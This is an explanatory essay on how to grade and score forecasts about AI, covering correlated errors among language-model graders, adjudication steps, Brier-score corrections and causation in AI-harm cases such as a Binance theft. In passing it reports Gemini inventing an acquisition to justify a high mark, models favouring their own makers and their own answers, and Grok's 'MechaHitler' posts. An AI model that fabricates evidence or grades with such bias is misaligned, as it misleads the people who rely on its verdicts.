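Few of the questions concern what AI can do. The researchers sorted them into twelve topics, none of which was AI. The largest were regulation, US government policy and economics. The error rate may therefore be higher than 5% for forecasts about AI, whose terms are often harder to define. However, newer models have since replaced both graders and may make fewer research mistakes.

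### When models make the same mistakes

Kota tested three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, on 1,189 Kalshi questions and checked their answers against the verdicts of Kalshi's staff. The models received the same sources and had to answer yes or no. Each model was right 81–82% of the time, and a majority vote was right 83% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 91% of the time.

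One question was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The correct answer was yes. All three models identified that the sources implied cuts of roughly $825 billion, but they answered no because no source stated that a bill had become law. A majority vote cannot fix an error that every grader makes, but allowing the models to answer "cannot decide" might have shown that the evidence was incomplete.

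The formula for the number of independent units in a group of related predictions also works for graders, with ρ as the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth

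9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes.

Adding more models with the same correlation could not make the panel worth more than 2.6 independent votes. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. On this and two similar tasks, human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes by the same measure, so their errors overlapped less.

Choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product descriptions, reports an average error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. It estimates that its 21 grader configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models were equivalent to 3.5 independent votes, and neither different families nor different styles of instruction eliminated the shared errors. These tasks were much simpler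 than researching a forecast, so the exact numbers may not carry over.

Disagreement between models is still a good sign that their grade may be wrong. When Kota's three models agreed, they were right 88% of the time, but when they split, the majority was right only 58% of the time. Answering "no" to every question would have scored 59%. When the models agreed and their average stated confidence was above the median, they were right 98% of the time. These questions made up just under half of the set. A project could let models grade such questions and send the rest to people.

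How much a project can rely on language models for grading depends on the subject. The models' confidence-weighted vote was right on 93% of sports questions but on only 58% of the 50 questions about companies, and many AI forecasts are about companies.

Kota also had the models read each other's reasoning and reconsider. This version was right only 76% of the time. Discussion brought no benefit: of 3,567 verdicts, the models changed 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. Because these changes nearly cancel out, most of the drop in accuracy must have been present before the models saw each other's reasoning. The counts therefore don't support the study's explanation that confident models talked others out of correct answers.

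Models can also reproduce most verdicts of human voters. Wen and colleagues found that five models each matched the final result on between 71% and 90% of 259 disputed Polymarket questions. This measures agreement with token holders, so a model that said Zelenskyy had worn a suit would count as wrong because the token holders voted that he had not. The researchers told the models to use only information from before each vote, but that could include traders' public arguments about the answer.

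### Automating the grading of old predictions

Arb Research's review of predictions by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein took about eight person-weeks. Spicer tried to repeat part of it with OpenAI models in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, using one newspaper article by Asimov. Arb had found 14 predictions in the article. The model found 15, which covered 10 of Arb's, and gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb did.

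Seven out of ten is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%. It may also overstate the agreement, because Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's. Dividing the text into predictions was less consistent than grading it. One model found between 6 and 17 predictions in the same article on different runs, and a newer one found between 12 and 17. A project that uses models to grade old prose should therefore have people settle the list of predictions first.

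Without a codebook, language models can give the same forecast opposite grades, as a second attempt shows. In *AI predictions 2025 report card*, dantaylorwatt asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to mark 16 of the writer's own AI predictions out of ten. One was that Microsoft or Amazon would buy a major AI start-up. ChatGPT gave it 1 and Claude gave it 0, but Gemini gave it 10, citing Microsoft's $9.5 billion purchase of "Synapse AI", a company and a purchase that Gemini had invented.

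Gemini's marks averaged 7.9, compared with 6.1 for ChatGPT and 6.4 for Claude. The request to all three assistants began "Review the AI predictions I made for 2025", which identified the person asking as the forecaster and may have encouraged generous marks. The writer also gave marks, apparently after reading the assistants' answers, and 12 of the 16 matched Claude's. The writer's marks therefore can't serve as an independent check on Claude's.

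Elaborate instructions don't necessarily make a model a better grader. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of instructing models to grade essays, biology answers, transcripts of AI agents ordering DNA, and responses to harmful requests. The most reliable method was to put the whole rubric in one plain prompt. On the responses to harmful requests, the average error of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was 10% of the scale with the original rubric and 44% with a version rewritten by an AI. On the essays, rewriting the rubric made almost no difference.

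With the plain rubric, GPT-4.1 was slightly more accurate than three non-experts on the essays and about as accurate as three other non-experts on the biology answers, at less than a thousandth of the cost. The models were old by 2026, and they were given all the material, whereas a forecast grader has to find it. Still, the results suggest giving a model the same codebook entry that people use and testing any AI-written version of that entry before relying on it.

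### When an AI grades forecasts about AI

A model that grades AI forecasts may have to judge its maker's products, its maker's chief executive or a competitor. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable about their own makers than about the other companies. Finke and Casper found no evidence of this bias in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. The models discussed the stories freely, so a grader that has to apply a codebook might show less bias.

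Claude gave Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, an F for his 90% forecast. This is one example of a model judging its maker harshly, but a single verdict can't rule out a bias that appears only in averages over many cases.

Models also tend to favour text they wrote. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every model ranked its own medical answers higher than outside models did. Hiding the models' names made little difference. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports a similar bias in OpenAI's GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but almost none in some weaker Claude models. This matters when a model grades a forecast it wrote, or weighs evidence another copy of it summarised.

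Organisers can test whether a model favours certain companies by changing the company names in invented cases. If a model marks a claim true when the evidence names Anthropic but false when the same evidence names Google, it should not grade forecasts about either company. For real forecasts, organisers should use models from at least two companies, exclude any model made by a company the forecast concerns, and have a person check the evidence. Employees of AI companies should not grade forecasts about their own employer either.

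### A procedure for settling disagreements

Adjudication turns differing verdicts into one result. A workable procedure for AI forecasts has six steps:

1. Before the deadline, the organisers name two graders, a tiebreaker and someone to hear appeals, and publish any stake these people have in the results.
2. Each grader works alone from the codebook. They record a verdict, archived copies of the evidence and the rule that decided the matter. A language model can be a third grader.
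3. If all the verdicts match, the result stands, but a new grader checks a random sample of these cases.
4. If the verdicts differ, the tiebreaker reads the reasons without the graders' names and settles the point in dispute. If the evidence or the wording cannot settle it, the organisers annul the forecast.
5. For two weeks, anyone can appeal by pointing to missed evidence or a misapplied rule. Someone who has not yet taken part makes the final decision.
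6. The organisers publish every original verdict and its reasons alongside the final result.

The graders' recorded reasons show what the tiebreaker must decide. Suppose a forecast said that Claude Sonnet 4 would score at least 80% on SWE-bench Verified. One grader marks it true, citing the 80.2% that the model reached with several attempts in parallel, and another marks it false, citing the 72.7% it reached without them. They agree about the facts, so the tiebreaker has to decide whether the codebook allows parallel attempts. The answer should apply to every forecast with the same wording. If the codebook gives no basis for choosing, annulling the forecast is fairer than picking a rule that decides the winner.

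If one grader has missed a document, the organisers can show it to both and ask for new verdicts, but they should keep the old ones.

Appeals find mistakes unevenly, because forecasters are more likely to challenge a verdict that hurts them than one that helps. The random checks in step 3 catch some errors that nobody has a reason to report. Arb's $5 reward for corrections encouraged outsiders to look for mistakes, and Polymarket's deposit discourages frivolous challenges. A small grading project probably needs a reward more than a deposit, since few people will otherwise check its work.

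At 13 minutes a question, a person could grade the 131 questions on which FutureSearch's models disagreed in about 28 hours, and a random 100 of the rest in another 22. The questions the models disagreed on would probably take longer than average, but the total should still be far below the 325 hours needed to grade the full set.

Publishing the original verdicts lets readers calculate agreement statistics, see which results depended on a tiebreak, and correct scores for grader error.

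## How should a forecast be scored when graders still disagree?

Adjudication gives most disputed forecasts a single result, but that result may be wrong, and no tiebreaker can settle a dispute that the wording leaves open. The scorer then has to decide how much a doubtful verdict should count.

Lehner and colleagues had this problem with 237 political events, whose probabilities readers had inferred from the wording of the documents. The raters who judged the outcomes agreed only 79% of the time, and some verdicts rested on one rater. The researchers also counted "Not sure, but I tend to think that it occurred" simply as "true". They therefore estimated how many verdicts were wrong and checked whether the errors distorted their results.

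### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose each of two raters gives the right answer with probability p, and one rater's errors have nothing to do with the other's. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their expected agreement is

A = p² + (1 − p)², which gives p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

With A = 0.79, p is 0.88, so each rater is wrong about 12% of the time. When two such raters agree, the probability that they are right rises to 0.88² / (0.88² + 0.12²) = 0.98.

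Lehner and colleagues used these figures to correct their calibration results. Wrong verdicts pull the share of events marked true towards 50%. If 75% of events happen and verdicts are 90% accurate, raters will mark only 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of them true. The researchers reversed this calculation:

real share = (observed share + accuracy − 1) / (2 × accuracy − 1).

Raters marked 41 of the 51 events with an inferred probability of about 0.9 as true, or 80.4%. The correction raised this to 84.2%, closer to 90%. The size of the change depends on how many verdicts came from two raters. The formula would have given 90% if every verdict had come from one rater, and about 82% if two raters had agreed on every event.

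Across all 187 scored events, the corrected calibration curve was nearly the same as the original, and Lehner and colleagues concluded that wrong verdicts had little effect on measured accuracy. Calibration was also similar to that in two earlier studies, where political analysts gave numerical probabilities.

### Testing the assumptions

The estimate of 88% depends most on the assumption that the raters' errors are independent. Two raters who rely on the same mistaken news report will agree and both be wrong. If e is the error rate and ρ the correlation between the raters' errors, expected agreement is

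A = 1 − 2e(1 − e)(1 − ρ).

With a correlation of 0.5, agreement of 79% implies that each rater is right only 70% of the time.

As a check, Lehner and colleagues accepted a verdict only if its estimated probability of being right was at least 85%, and got the same verdicts as before. But the check could not have changed anything, because at 88% accuracy even a single rater's verdict passes that threshold. A correlation of just 0.2 would lower accuracy to 84.5%, which would exclude every event judged by only one rater.

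The researchers also assumed that all raters were equally accurate. This assumption hardly affects the average accuracy. If one rater is right 95% of the time, the other must be right 82% of the time to produce 79% agreement, and their average is still between 88% and 89%. The assumption matters more for individual events, because a lone verdict from the more accurate rater deserves more trust.

A less safe assumption is that raters are equally good at recognising events that happened and events that didn't. Graders of AI forecasts often depend on what companies choose to publish, so they may miss events that happened more often than they record events that didn't. If raters missed 12% of the events that happened and made no other errors, the 80.4% would become 91%. If they made only the opposite error, at the same rate, it would become 78%.

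Finally, the procedure gives each event a 50% chance of having happened before anyone looks at the evidence. This doesn't affect the corrected shares if the two kinds of error are equally common, but it does affect how likely a single verdict is to be right. If 80% of similar events happen, a single "true" from an 88% accurate rater is right 97% of the time, and a single "false" only 65% of the time.

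A scorer can use the base rate of similar events as the starting probability, but should not use the forecast itself, because forecasters could then weaken the effect of a ruling against them by being confident. If a forecaster had said 98% and one rater ruled the event false, the calculation would still give an 87% chance that it had happened.

### What grader error does to a Brier score

Grader error can matter more for Brier scores than it did for Lehner and colleagues' calibration curve. A perfect forecaster, who gives 100% to everything that happens and 0% to everything else, should score 0. If 12% of verdicts are wrong, each wrong one adds a full point, and the expected score is 0.12. For a calibrated forecaster who says f, errors at rate e add an average of

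e(1 − 2f)².

If graders mark 12% of both yes and no outcomes wrongly, the expected Brier score of a calibrated forecast does not change at 50%, but rises by 0.02 at 70% and by 0.11 at 98%.

The errors also change which probability is best to report. Someone who believes an event is 98% likely should expect a "true" verdict with probability 0.98 × 0.88 + 0.02 × 0.12 = 0.865, and so gets the best expected score by saying about 86%. Suppose two people forecast the same 100 events, 98 of which happen:

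| Stated probability | Expected score with correct verdicts | Expected score with 12% of verdicts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.020 | 0.130 |
| 86% | 0.034 | 0.117 |

The forecaster who says 86% is better at predicting graders' verdicts, even though the one who says 98% is better at predicting events. *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* (Ferro, 2017) describes the same problem in weather forecasting. Because the observations used for scoring contain errors, scores such as the Brier score favour good forecasts of the observation over good forecasts of the truth.

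Ferro adds that changes in the quality of observations can hide changes in forecasting skill. If a better codebook cut graders' error rate from 12% to 5%, a perfect forecaster's score would improve from 0.12 to 0.05 without any change in the forecasts. Error rates can be much lower for carefully written questions. An expert who checked a sample of verdicts for Bosse and colleagues found that 2 of 100 were the opposite of the correct verdict, which would add about 0.02 to a perfect forecaster's score.

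### Five ways to score a split verdict

Suppose three of five graders say that an event happened and two say that it didn't. One forecaster had given it 90% and another 60%. Their Brier scores depend on how the scorer treats the split:

| Method | Forecast of 90% | Forecast of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Share of graders as the outcome (0.6) | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Average of the scores under each grader's verdict | 0.33 | 0.24 |
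| Annulment | No score | No score |
| Best and worst case | 0.01 to 0.81 | 0.16 to 0.36 |

The first forecaster scores better against the majority verdict, but the second scores better against the share of graders who said yes, or when scores are averaged over graders. Using the majority verdict also treats a 3–2 split as unanimous, so if one grader in the majority changed their mind, the first forecaster's score would go from 0.01 to 0.81. With the share of graders as the outcome, it would go only from 0.09 to 0.25.

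When forecasters answered the same questions, averaging their scores over the graders always gives the same ranking as scoring them against the share of graders who said yes. If that share is s, the average score is higher by s(1 − s), whatever the forecast. Here the difference is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both forecasters.

The choice matters when people forecast different things, as pundits do. Under the share method, someone who gives a vague claim 60% gets a perfect score if the graders split 3–2 in favor. Under averaging, nobody can score better than 0.24 on that claim, which is about what a permanent 50% would score. Averaging is better for comparing pundits because it penalizes unclear wording. Both methods still reward predicting the graders, since forecasters get the best expected score by stating the share of graders likely to say yes.

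Prediction markets already use fractional outcomes. In *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, a discussion about Manifold, one user suggests settling a disputed market at a probability as a compromise. In *Zvi's Manifold Markets House Rules*, Zvi promises to look for a yes or a no first. If an ambiguous market can't be resolved any other way, it settles by default at the market price, excluding manipulation.

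The market price is a poor substitute for graders' verdicts when the aim is to measure skill. Independent graders have to look at what happened, but the price is the forecasters' own collective opinion, so a forecaster who copied it would get a perfect score.

Reporting each forecaster's best and worst possible scores is the most cautious method. It doesn't rank forecasters whose ranges overlap, but it shows readers when a ranking depends on disputed verdicts.

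### How dropping disputed forecasts flatters vague ones

Forecasting platforms and researchers usually annul a question when graders still disagree. Metaculus does not score annulled or ambiguous questions in its competitions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of whether AI models make similar forecasting errors, excluded questions with ambiguous resolutions when it selected its 568 Metaculus questions.

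Dropping disputed claims is fair to people who all answered the same questions, because everyone loses the same ones. It can be unfair when forecasters write their own claims. Suppose two pundits, one precise and one vague, each give 80% to 100 claims, and 60 of each pundit's claims come true on the most natural reading. Graders agree on all of the precise pundit's claims, which earn a Brier score of 0.28. They disagree on 30 of the vague pundit's claims, made up of 25 of the 40 failures and 5 of the 60 successes. If the scorer drops those 30, 55 of the remaining 70 came true, or 79%. The vague pundit looks almost perfectly calibrated and gets a better score of 0.17, although both pundits were equally good at forecasting.

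The example assumes that graders disagree more often about forecasts that failed than about those that came true. This is plausible because a vague forecast that failed can usually be read in a way that makes it nearly right, while few people dispute an obvious success. The bias can also go in the other direction, for example if graders lack public evidence of things that did happen.

Averaging over graders reduces the distortion. If the graders split evenly on the 30 disputed claims, each claim adds 0.34 and the vague pundit's score is 0.22. That is still better than 0.28, so a scorecard should also give the number of disputed claims.

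Forecasters who expect to lose have a reason to ask for annulment. The same Manifold user thinks a trader "demanding" annulment is a strong sign that the market should get a proper resolution. A project can limit this pressure by deciding whether to annul a question without looking at the forecasters' probabilities.

Dropping events without a usable verdict can substantially change the share counted as having happened. In Lehner and colleagues' results, 115 of the 187 events with a usable verdict happened, or 61%. The share for all 237 events could be anywhere from 49%, if none of the other 50 happened, to 70%, if all of them did.

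The average gap between the inferred probability and the outcome is also uncertain. It was 0.356 on the scored events. If the 50 unscored events had an inferred probability of about 0.7, the average for all 237 could be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.43, depending on how many of those 50 came true. The correction for wrong verdicts does not cover this uncertainty, because it applies only to events that received a verdict.

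The documents' writers also chose which forecasts to publish, and this made them look less accurate, because short reports on difficult topics tend to leave out easy calls. Lehner and colleagues calculate that a perfectly calibrated forecaster who published only forecasts close to 75% would have an average error of at least 0.37. They therefore trust the calibration results more than the average error.

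### Correcting scores for grader error

If the graders' error rate is known, a scorer can remove its average effect. Ferro derived an error-corrected Brier score for this purpose. The computer scientists Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, reached an equivalent formula while studying how to reward honest predictions when nobody can observe the truth directly. Let S be the ordinary score under the recorded verdict and S′ the score under the opposite verdict. If true and false events have the same error rate e, then

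corrected score = S + e(S − S′) / (1 − 2e).

For a forecast of 90% and a grader error rate of 12%, a "true" verdict gives a score of −0.116 and a "false" verdict gives 0.936. The first score is below zero, normally the perfect score, to offset the cases where the grader is wrong. If the event happened, the expected score is 0.88 × (−0.116) + 0.12 × 0.936 = 0.01, the same score an error-free grader would give. With this correction, a forecaster who believes the probability is 98% gets the best expected score by forecasting 98%.

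The correction adds random variation. At a 12% error rate, the corrected score has about 1.7 times the variance of the uncorrected one, so a scorer needs about 1.7 times as many forecasts for the same precision. At 30%, the factor is about six.

The correction also requires graders' errors to be unrelated to the forecast among events with the same true outcome. This condition fails if graders know what a famous forecaster predicted and lean towards it. It can also fail when graders are unbiased, because borderline events are often hard both to predict and to grade.

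When temperature datasets disagree, the choice of dataset can change which weather model scores better. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (2026) compared AI weather models with a leading physics-based model, using two datasets that sometimes disagreed about whether a temperature had passed a threshold. The AI models did better on one dataset. On the other, the two types were nearly equal at moderate thresholds, and the physics-based model did better at the highest.

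The researchers then let the correction's error rate vary with the forecast. The AI models came out ahead on both datasets, so the correction changed the result of one comparison. However, this version no longer guarantees that honest probabilities get the best expected score. The researchers consider the results unreliable when the two error rates add up to more than 95%, because the verdicts then contain almost no information.

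### Estimating error rates from agreement

Graders' error rates are rarely known, but Liu and Chen show how to estimate them from three independent graders. Let u be the probability that a grader marks a true event true, and v the probability that a grader marks a false event true. The scorer counts the share of "true" verdicts (c₁), how often two graders both say true (c₂) and how often all three do (c₃). Then

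u + v = (c₃ − c₁c₂) / (c₂ − c₁²) and uv = (c₁c₃ − c₂²) / (c₂ − c₁²).

Suppose the three shares are 0.275, 0.194 and 0.154. Using the unrounded shares, the two probabilities add up to 0.85 and multiply to 0.04, so they are 0.80 and 0.05. Graders therefore miss 20% of the events that happened and wrongly accept 5% of those that didn't. The share of events that happened is (0.275 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 30%.

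The same counts would arise if 70% of the events had happened and the graders were usually wrong. The scorer therefore has to either know whether most of the events happened or assume that graders do better than chance. Two graders produce too few counts to find all three unknowns, so Lehner and colleagues needed stronger assumptions.

Liu and Chen tested the method on questions with known answers. For one set about US capital cities, the estimated error rates of 45% and 22% matched the true rates. For skin lesions, the estimates were 13% and 29%, but the true rates were 29% and 43%. People probably misjudged the same lesions, and their agreement on wrong answers made them look more accurate than they were. AI models that grade forecasts share errors too, so the method would probably underestimate their error rates.

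Surrogate scoring uses other participants' predictions in place of verdicts, so it can score forecasts without the outcomes. In a forecasting competition with more than 1,000 participants, its scores were close to the true Brier scores. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project in which participants forecast whether published research findings would hold up when repeated. The project used surrogate scoring to reward honest forecasts on questions that would never resolve.

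An older method estimates a separate error rate for each grader. Dawid and Skene proposed it in 1979 to recover patients' true responses from recorded answers, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). The Dawid–Skene model treats the truth about each item as unknown. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that each grader has a table of probabilities, which shows how likely they are to give each possible answer when a particular answer is true.

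For yes-or-no items, *Error Rate Bounds in Crowdsourcing Models* (2013) distinguishes a full model, in which each rater has separate accuracies for positive and negative cases, from a symmetric version, in which each rater has one accuracy for both. Lehner and colleagues' estimate is equivalent to the symmetric version with all raters equally accurate.

*DAiSEE* (2016) describes the procedure, which it used to label videos of people as bored, confused, engaged or frustrated. The computer starts with the most likely label for each clip, based on all the labelers' answers. It estimates each labeler's error rates by comparing their answers with those labels, then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to labelers with low error rates. It repeats the last two steps until it meets a stopping rule.

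The weights can overturn a majority. Suppose the three graders who said yes are each right 70% of the time and the two who said no are each right 95% of the time. With equal starting odds, the odds that the event happened are

(0.70/0.30)³ × (0.05/0.95)² = 0.035,

or a probability of about 3%.

The model estimates each grader's accuracy from their agreement with the other graders, because the correct verdicts aren't known. If three of five graders wrongly believe that "merged code" includes throwaway scripts, the model will tend to rate them as accurate and the two careful graders as unreliable. Including some past forecasts with undisputed verdicts would help expose this error.

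Every method in this family assumes that one correct verdict exists. That assumption is reasonable when graders disagree because some of them missed a document, but much less so when they disagree about what a word such as Altman's "materially" requires. For disputes about meaning, averaging over graders or reporting the best-case and worst-case scores reflects the disagreement more accurately.

### Partial credit

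A grader may also give a middle verdict without disagreeing with anyone. The State of AI Report did so for 13 of its 69 graded forecasts. It defines a partial hit as a forecast that was directionally right but failed a specific condition, such as a threshold that events approached without crossing. The success rate depends on how the partial hits count:

| Forecasts made in | Hits, partials, misses | Partials count as misses | Half credit | Partials count as hits | Partials dropped |
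|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5, 2, 3 | 50% | 60% | 70% | 63% |
| 2025 | 2, 5, 3 | 20% | 45% | 70% | 40% |
| All years | 33, 13, 23 | 48% | 57% | 67% | 59% |

The 2025 forecasts did much worse than the 2024 forecasts if only full hits count, but equally well if partial hits count too.

In State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*, the grade "partial" covers several different situations. A forecast of at least five new quantum machine learning start-ups was partial because only about four appeared. Another was partial because it was "not entirely clear how to evaluate this". A forecast that a generative AI company would face an investigation over the 2024 US election was partial with the reason "Not yet, but there's still time". Yet a forecast that someone would spend more than $1 billion training one model was a miss with nearly the same reason, "Not quite yet — let's give it another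 year".

Some full hits were also graded generously. One forecast was that small image-recognition models would match the best score on a standard test with a tenth as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The model cited as evidence scored 89.53%, against 90.88% for the leader, and had about a fifth as many parameters, so the forecast was at best a partial hit under the report's own definition.

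The State of AI Report grades its own forecasts and advises readers to treat partial hits "with appropriate suspicion". It publishes a reason for every verdict, which lets readers find these inconsistencies.

Giving half credit for a near miss is different from recording an outcome of 0.5 when graders split. If a forecast says there will be at least five start-ups and there are four, everyone can agree that it is false. If the forecaster had given it 90%, recording the outcome as 0.5 would reduce the Brier score from 0.81 to 0.16. A better way to reward near misses is to ask for separate probabilities of at least three, five and ten start-ups. Someone who expected about five would then get credit for the first threshold, and graders could still mark each forecast true or false.

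## How can forecasts of harm from AI be graded?

To grade a forecast about what AI can do, a grader has to find out whether a system has done it. For a forecast of harm, the grader also has to judge whether AI caused the harm, which might have happened anyway. The grader then has to measure the damage, often without access to evidence that companies or governments keep secret. The most extreme forecasts, such as human extinction, could not be graded if they came true, because nobody would be left to do it.

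One possible forecast is "an AI-enabled cyberattack causes over $1 billion in losses by the end of 2026". On or around 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026). The theft met the deadline, but graders can disagree about whether it was "AI-enabled".

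### Did AI cause the Binance theft?

Binance published its first account of the hack on 3 November. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* reports that the operation began in June and involved a fake job interview. On 20 October the attackers also used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help them reach two more engineers' computers. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told the newspaper that only this step was new and that none of the others required an AI model.

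The verdict depends on how the resolution criteria define "AI-enabled":

| Definition | What the grader asks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI used at all | Did the attackers use an AI system at any step? | True |
| AI necessary | Would the theft have failed without AI? | Cannot decide |
| AI the main cause | Did AI contribute more than any other factor? | Probably false |

Asking whether the attackers used AI at all gives the clearest answer, although graders would have to rely on Binance's own account of what happened. But engineers at many companies now work with AI tools, so almost any large theft may soon involve AI somewhere. The forecast would then be little more than a forecast of large thefts.

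Asking whether the harm would have happened without AI is closer to what most people mean by cause. Lawyers call this the "but for" test. Binance has not disclosed how the attackers exploited the tool, so outsiders cannot tell whether the attackers had another way in. Even full disclosure might not settle the question, because attackers who found one route closed could have tried a second fake interview.

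Graders can also apply the test either to the theft as the attackers carried it out or to a theft of that size. The AI tool may have been necessary for the first but not the second. The FBI has linked the same group to a $1.5 billion theft from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, so the group did not need Binance's tool to steal more than $1 billion.

A grader deciding whether AI was the main cause has to weigh its role against the fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission. Segal describes AI as one step among several, which suggests the forecast was false. But graders have no agreed way to weigh causes. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were*, blamed "vibe coding", or letting AI write software with little checking. A grader who accepted that explanation could mark the forecast true.

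The forecaster might instead have meant AI that the attackers brought with them. According to Constantin's headline, the hackers used AI, but the article explains that this was security experts' unconfirmed assessment, so under this definition the verdict would be "cannot decide".

Early commentary is poor evidence on any of these definitions. *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) linked the Binance theft to AI hacking four days before Binance published its account. *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reported that Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, was blaming AI for the breach, but it quoted him as saying only that AI is "making hacking so much easier now".

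Zhao's remark is really about how often attacks succeed, which no single theft can show. Epidemiologists deal with a similar problem when they estimate how many cancers smoking causes. If r₁ is the rate of harm with the suspected cause and r₀ the rate without it, the share of cases due to that cause is

(r₁ − r₀) / r₁.

If AI raised the number of billion-dollar thefts from one a decade to three, two of the three would be due to AI, even if nobody could say which two. The rate without AI, r₀, is hard to estimate because attackers and victims everywhere gained access to AI at about the same time.

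For a single attack, the most practical criteria name a step in the attack and a source that must confirm it. For example, the forecast could count as true if the victim, a government or an independent investigator states by 30 June 2027 that an AI system gave the attackers control of at least one computer or account. The Binance theft would qualify. These criteria don't establish that AI was necessary, which would need a separate forecast judged by a panel of investigators.

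### Counting the damage

Binance valued the affected assets at $6.34 billion, but warned that the figure could change with token prices, as EconoTimes' *Binance Says Oct. 29 Breach Affected $6.34 Billion in Digital Assets* (2026) reports. By 3 November about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted. Binance (2026) also promised to absorb the loss itself and began buying replacement assets for its users. Graders could therefore calculate at least four figures for "losses":

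| What the grader counts | Amount | Over $1 billion? | Over $5 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All affected assets | $6.34 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Affected assets minus those frozen or intercepted | $3.49 billion | Yes | No |
| Assets Binance had not replaced by 31 October | About $0.13 billion | No | No |
| Stolen assets that users have to pay for | None, if Binance keeps its promise | No | No |

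The third figure is a mistake a hurried grader could easily make. Binance had replaced 98% of the assets by 31 October, but largely with its own money, so the company bore the loss instead of its users. The other three figures are defensible answers to different questions. Criteria should therefore specify whose losses count, use prices at the time of the theft, and set a date after which graders stop subtracting recovered funds.

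They should also specify whether one attack has to cause the whole loss. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its April entry *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Cause Major Losses in Crypto Industry* (2026) puts losses at over $1.4 billion in a year, but the theft it names, from the Drift protocol, came to $285 million. If losses from separate attacks can be added together, a forecast that "AI-enabled cyberattacks" would cause $1 billion in losses could have come true more than six months before the Binance theft. The grader would still have to check that AI played a part in each theft in the total.

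### How incident databases code cause and severity

Graders can consult databases of AI incidents, but these usually record only that AI was involved in a harm, which is much weaker than showing that it was necessary. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, lists who developed and deployed the AI system, who suffered harm and which system was implicated. In the database's *Cryptocurrency exchanges*, the entry on the Binance theft lists the company's internal AI tool as an implicated system and the North Korean government as a deployer.

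Another coder could reasonably fill in those fields differently. Binance had given the tool to its engineers before the attackers hijacked it, so Binance could count as a deployer too. The database lists owners of cryptocurrency wallets among those harmed. Binance promised to cover the loss, so a coder who counted only financial losses might leave them out, but one who counted inconvenience would include them because Binance had suspended withdrawals.

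The OECD's monitor builds its entries automatically from news coverage and publishes a reason for each label. It classed the crypto thefts in the April entry as an AI incident because AI had made attacks "more effective and frequent". By that standard, AI only has to contribute to the harm. Another entry, OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026), describes how Binance used AI to stop $10.53 billion in risky transfers. Anyone who counted entries without reading them would mix harm that AI did with harm it prevented.

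Counts of incidents also depend on what editors treat as one case. The AI Incident Database has one record for the Binance theft and one for a series of phishing campaigns by hackers from North Korea, Iran, Russia and China (*Alleged State-Sponsored Hackers Escalate Purported Phishing Attacks Using Artificial Intelligence*). A forecast that the database will add 500 incidents next year is therefore partly a forecast of how its editors will group events into incidents.

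Severity codes tend to be broad. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wrote one of the taxonomies that annotators apply to the database's records. It distinguishes harm that definitely occurred from near misses and from risks that could lead to harm later. These categories help graders judge a forecast that AI will injure someone, but not one with a $1 billion threshold.

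In a database of accepted AI incidents, coders would answer "yes" to AI involvement for almost every record. The kappa statistic can then be low even when coders nearly always agree, which is known as the kappa paradox. Measuring agreement on AI involvement therefore requires also showing coders reports that the editors rejected. Agreement on cause and severity should be measured separately, since two coders can agree that AI was involved but disagree about the incident's cause or severity.

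### The Grok incident

Causes are also hard to separate when the harm is something a chatbot wrote. *AI 2027* forecast that by late 2025 there would no longer be "any incidents so extreme as in 2023–2024" in real use. Its examples of those incidents were Google's Gemini telling a user to die and the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney. According to a footnote, these incidents were interesting because users did not seem to have prompted or encouraged them.

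In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in public posts and called itself "MechaHitler". The AI Futures Project considered this as extreme as the earlier incidents, but was unsure how far it counted against the forecast, because Grok was acting partly autonomously and partly in response to users. xAI said a change to Grok's instructions had led it to echo extremist posts. The footnote covers the influence of users but not of a developer's instructions.

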